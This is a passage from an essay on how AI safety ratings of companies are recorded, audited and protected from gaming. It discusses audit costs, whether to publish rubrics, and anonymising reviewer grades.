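The basic record takes little work if the rater fills it in while scoring. Testing software can save versions, settings and answers automatically, and someone who reads a model card can note the date in a few seconds. A year later, it may be impossible to reconstruct these details, because the developer may have replaced the document and the model.

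Audits take a lot of work. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and about 27 person-weeks of work, examining one question. Repeating that at all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take about five person-years. A small nonprofit can't afford this, so only large commercial raters could meet a rule that required it. It is more realistic to require the basic record from every rater and reserve audits for scores that a regulator or large buyer relies on.

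Openness also makes the score easier to game. A developer that knows the rubric and the weights can work on whichever points are easiest to gain. In the invented example, raising Orin's privacy score by ten points would add three points to the total, even if the developer did it by rewriting the model card. But if the rubric is secret, companies can't learn what to fix, and those that hire the rater as a consultant may find out anyway. It makes more sense to publish the rubric and keep the test questions private, as long as the rubric rewards desirable behaviour.

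Reviewers may also be less frank if companies can see who gave which grade. A specialist who hopes for a job, a grant or access to data from a developer has a reason to be lenient, and such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. A panel could publish the lowest, median and highest grades for each domain without names, and let an auditor check the individual grades in confidence. This would reduce the pressure on reviewers without hiding all disagreement.
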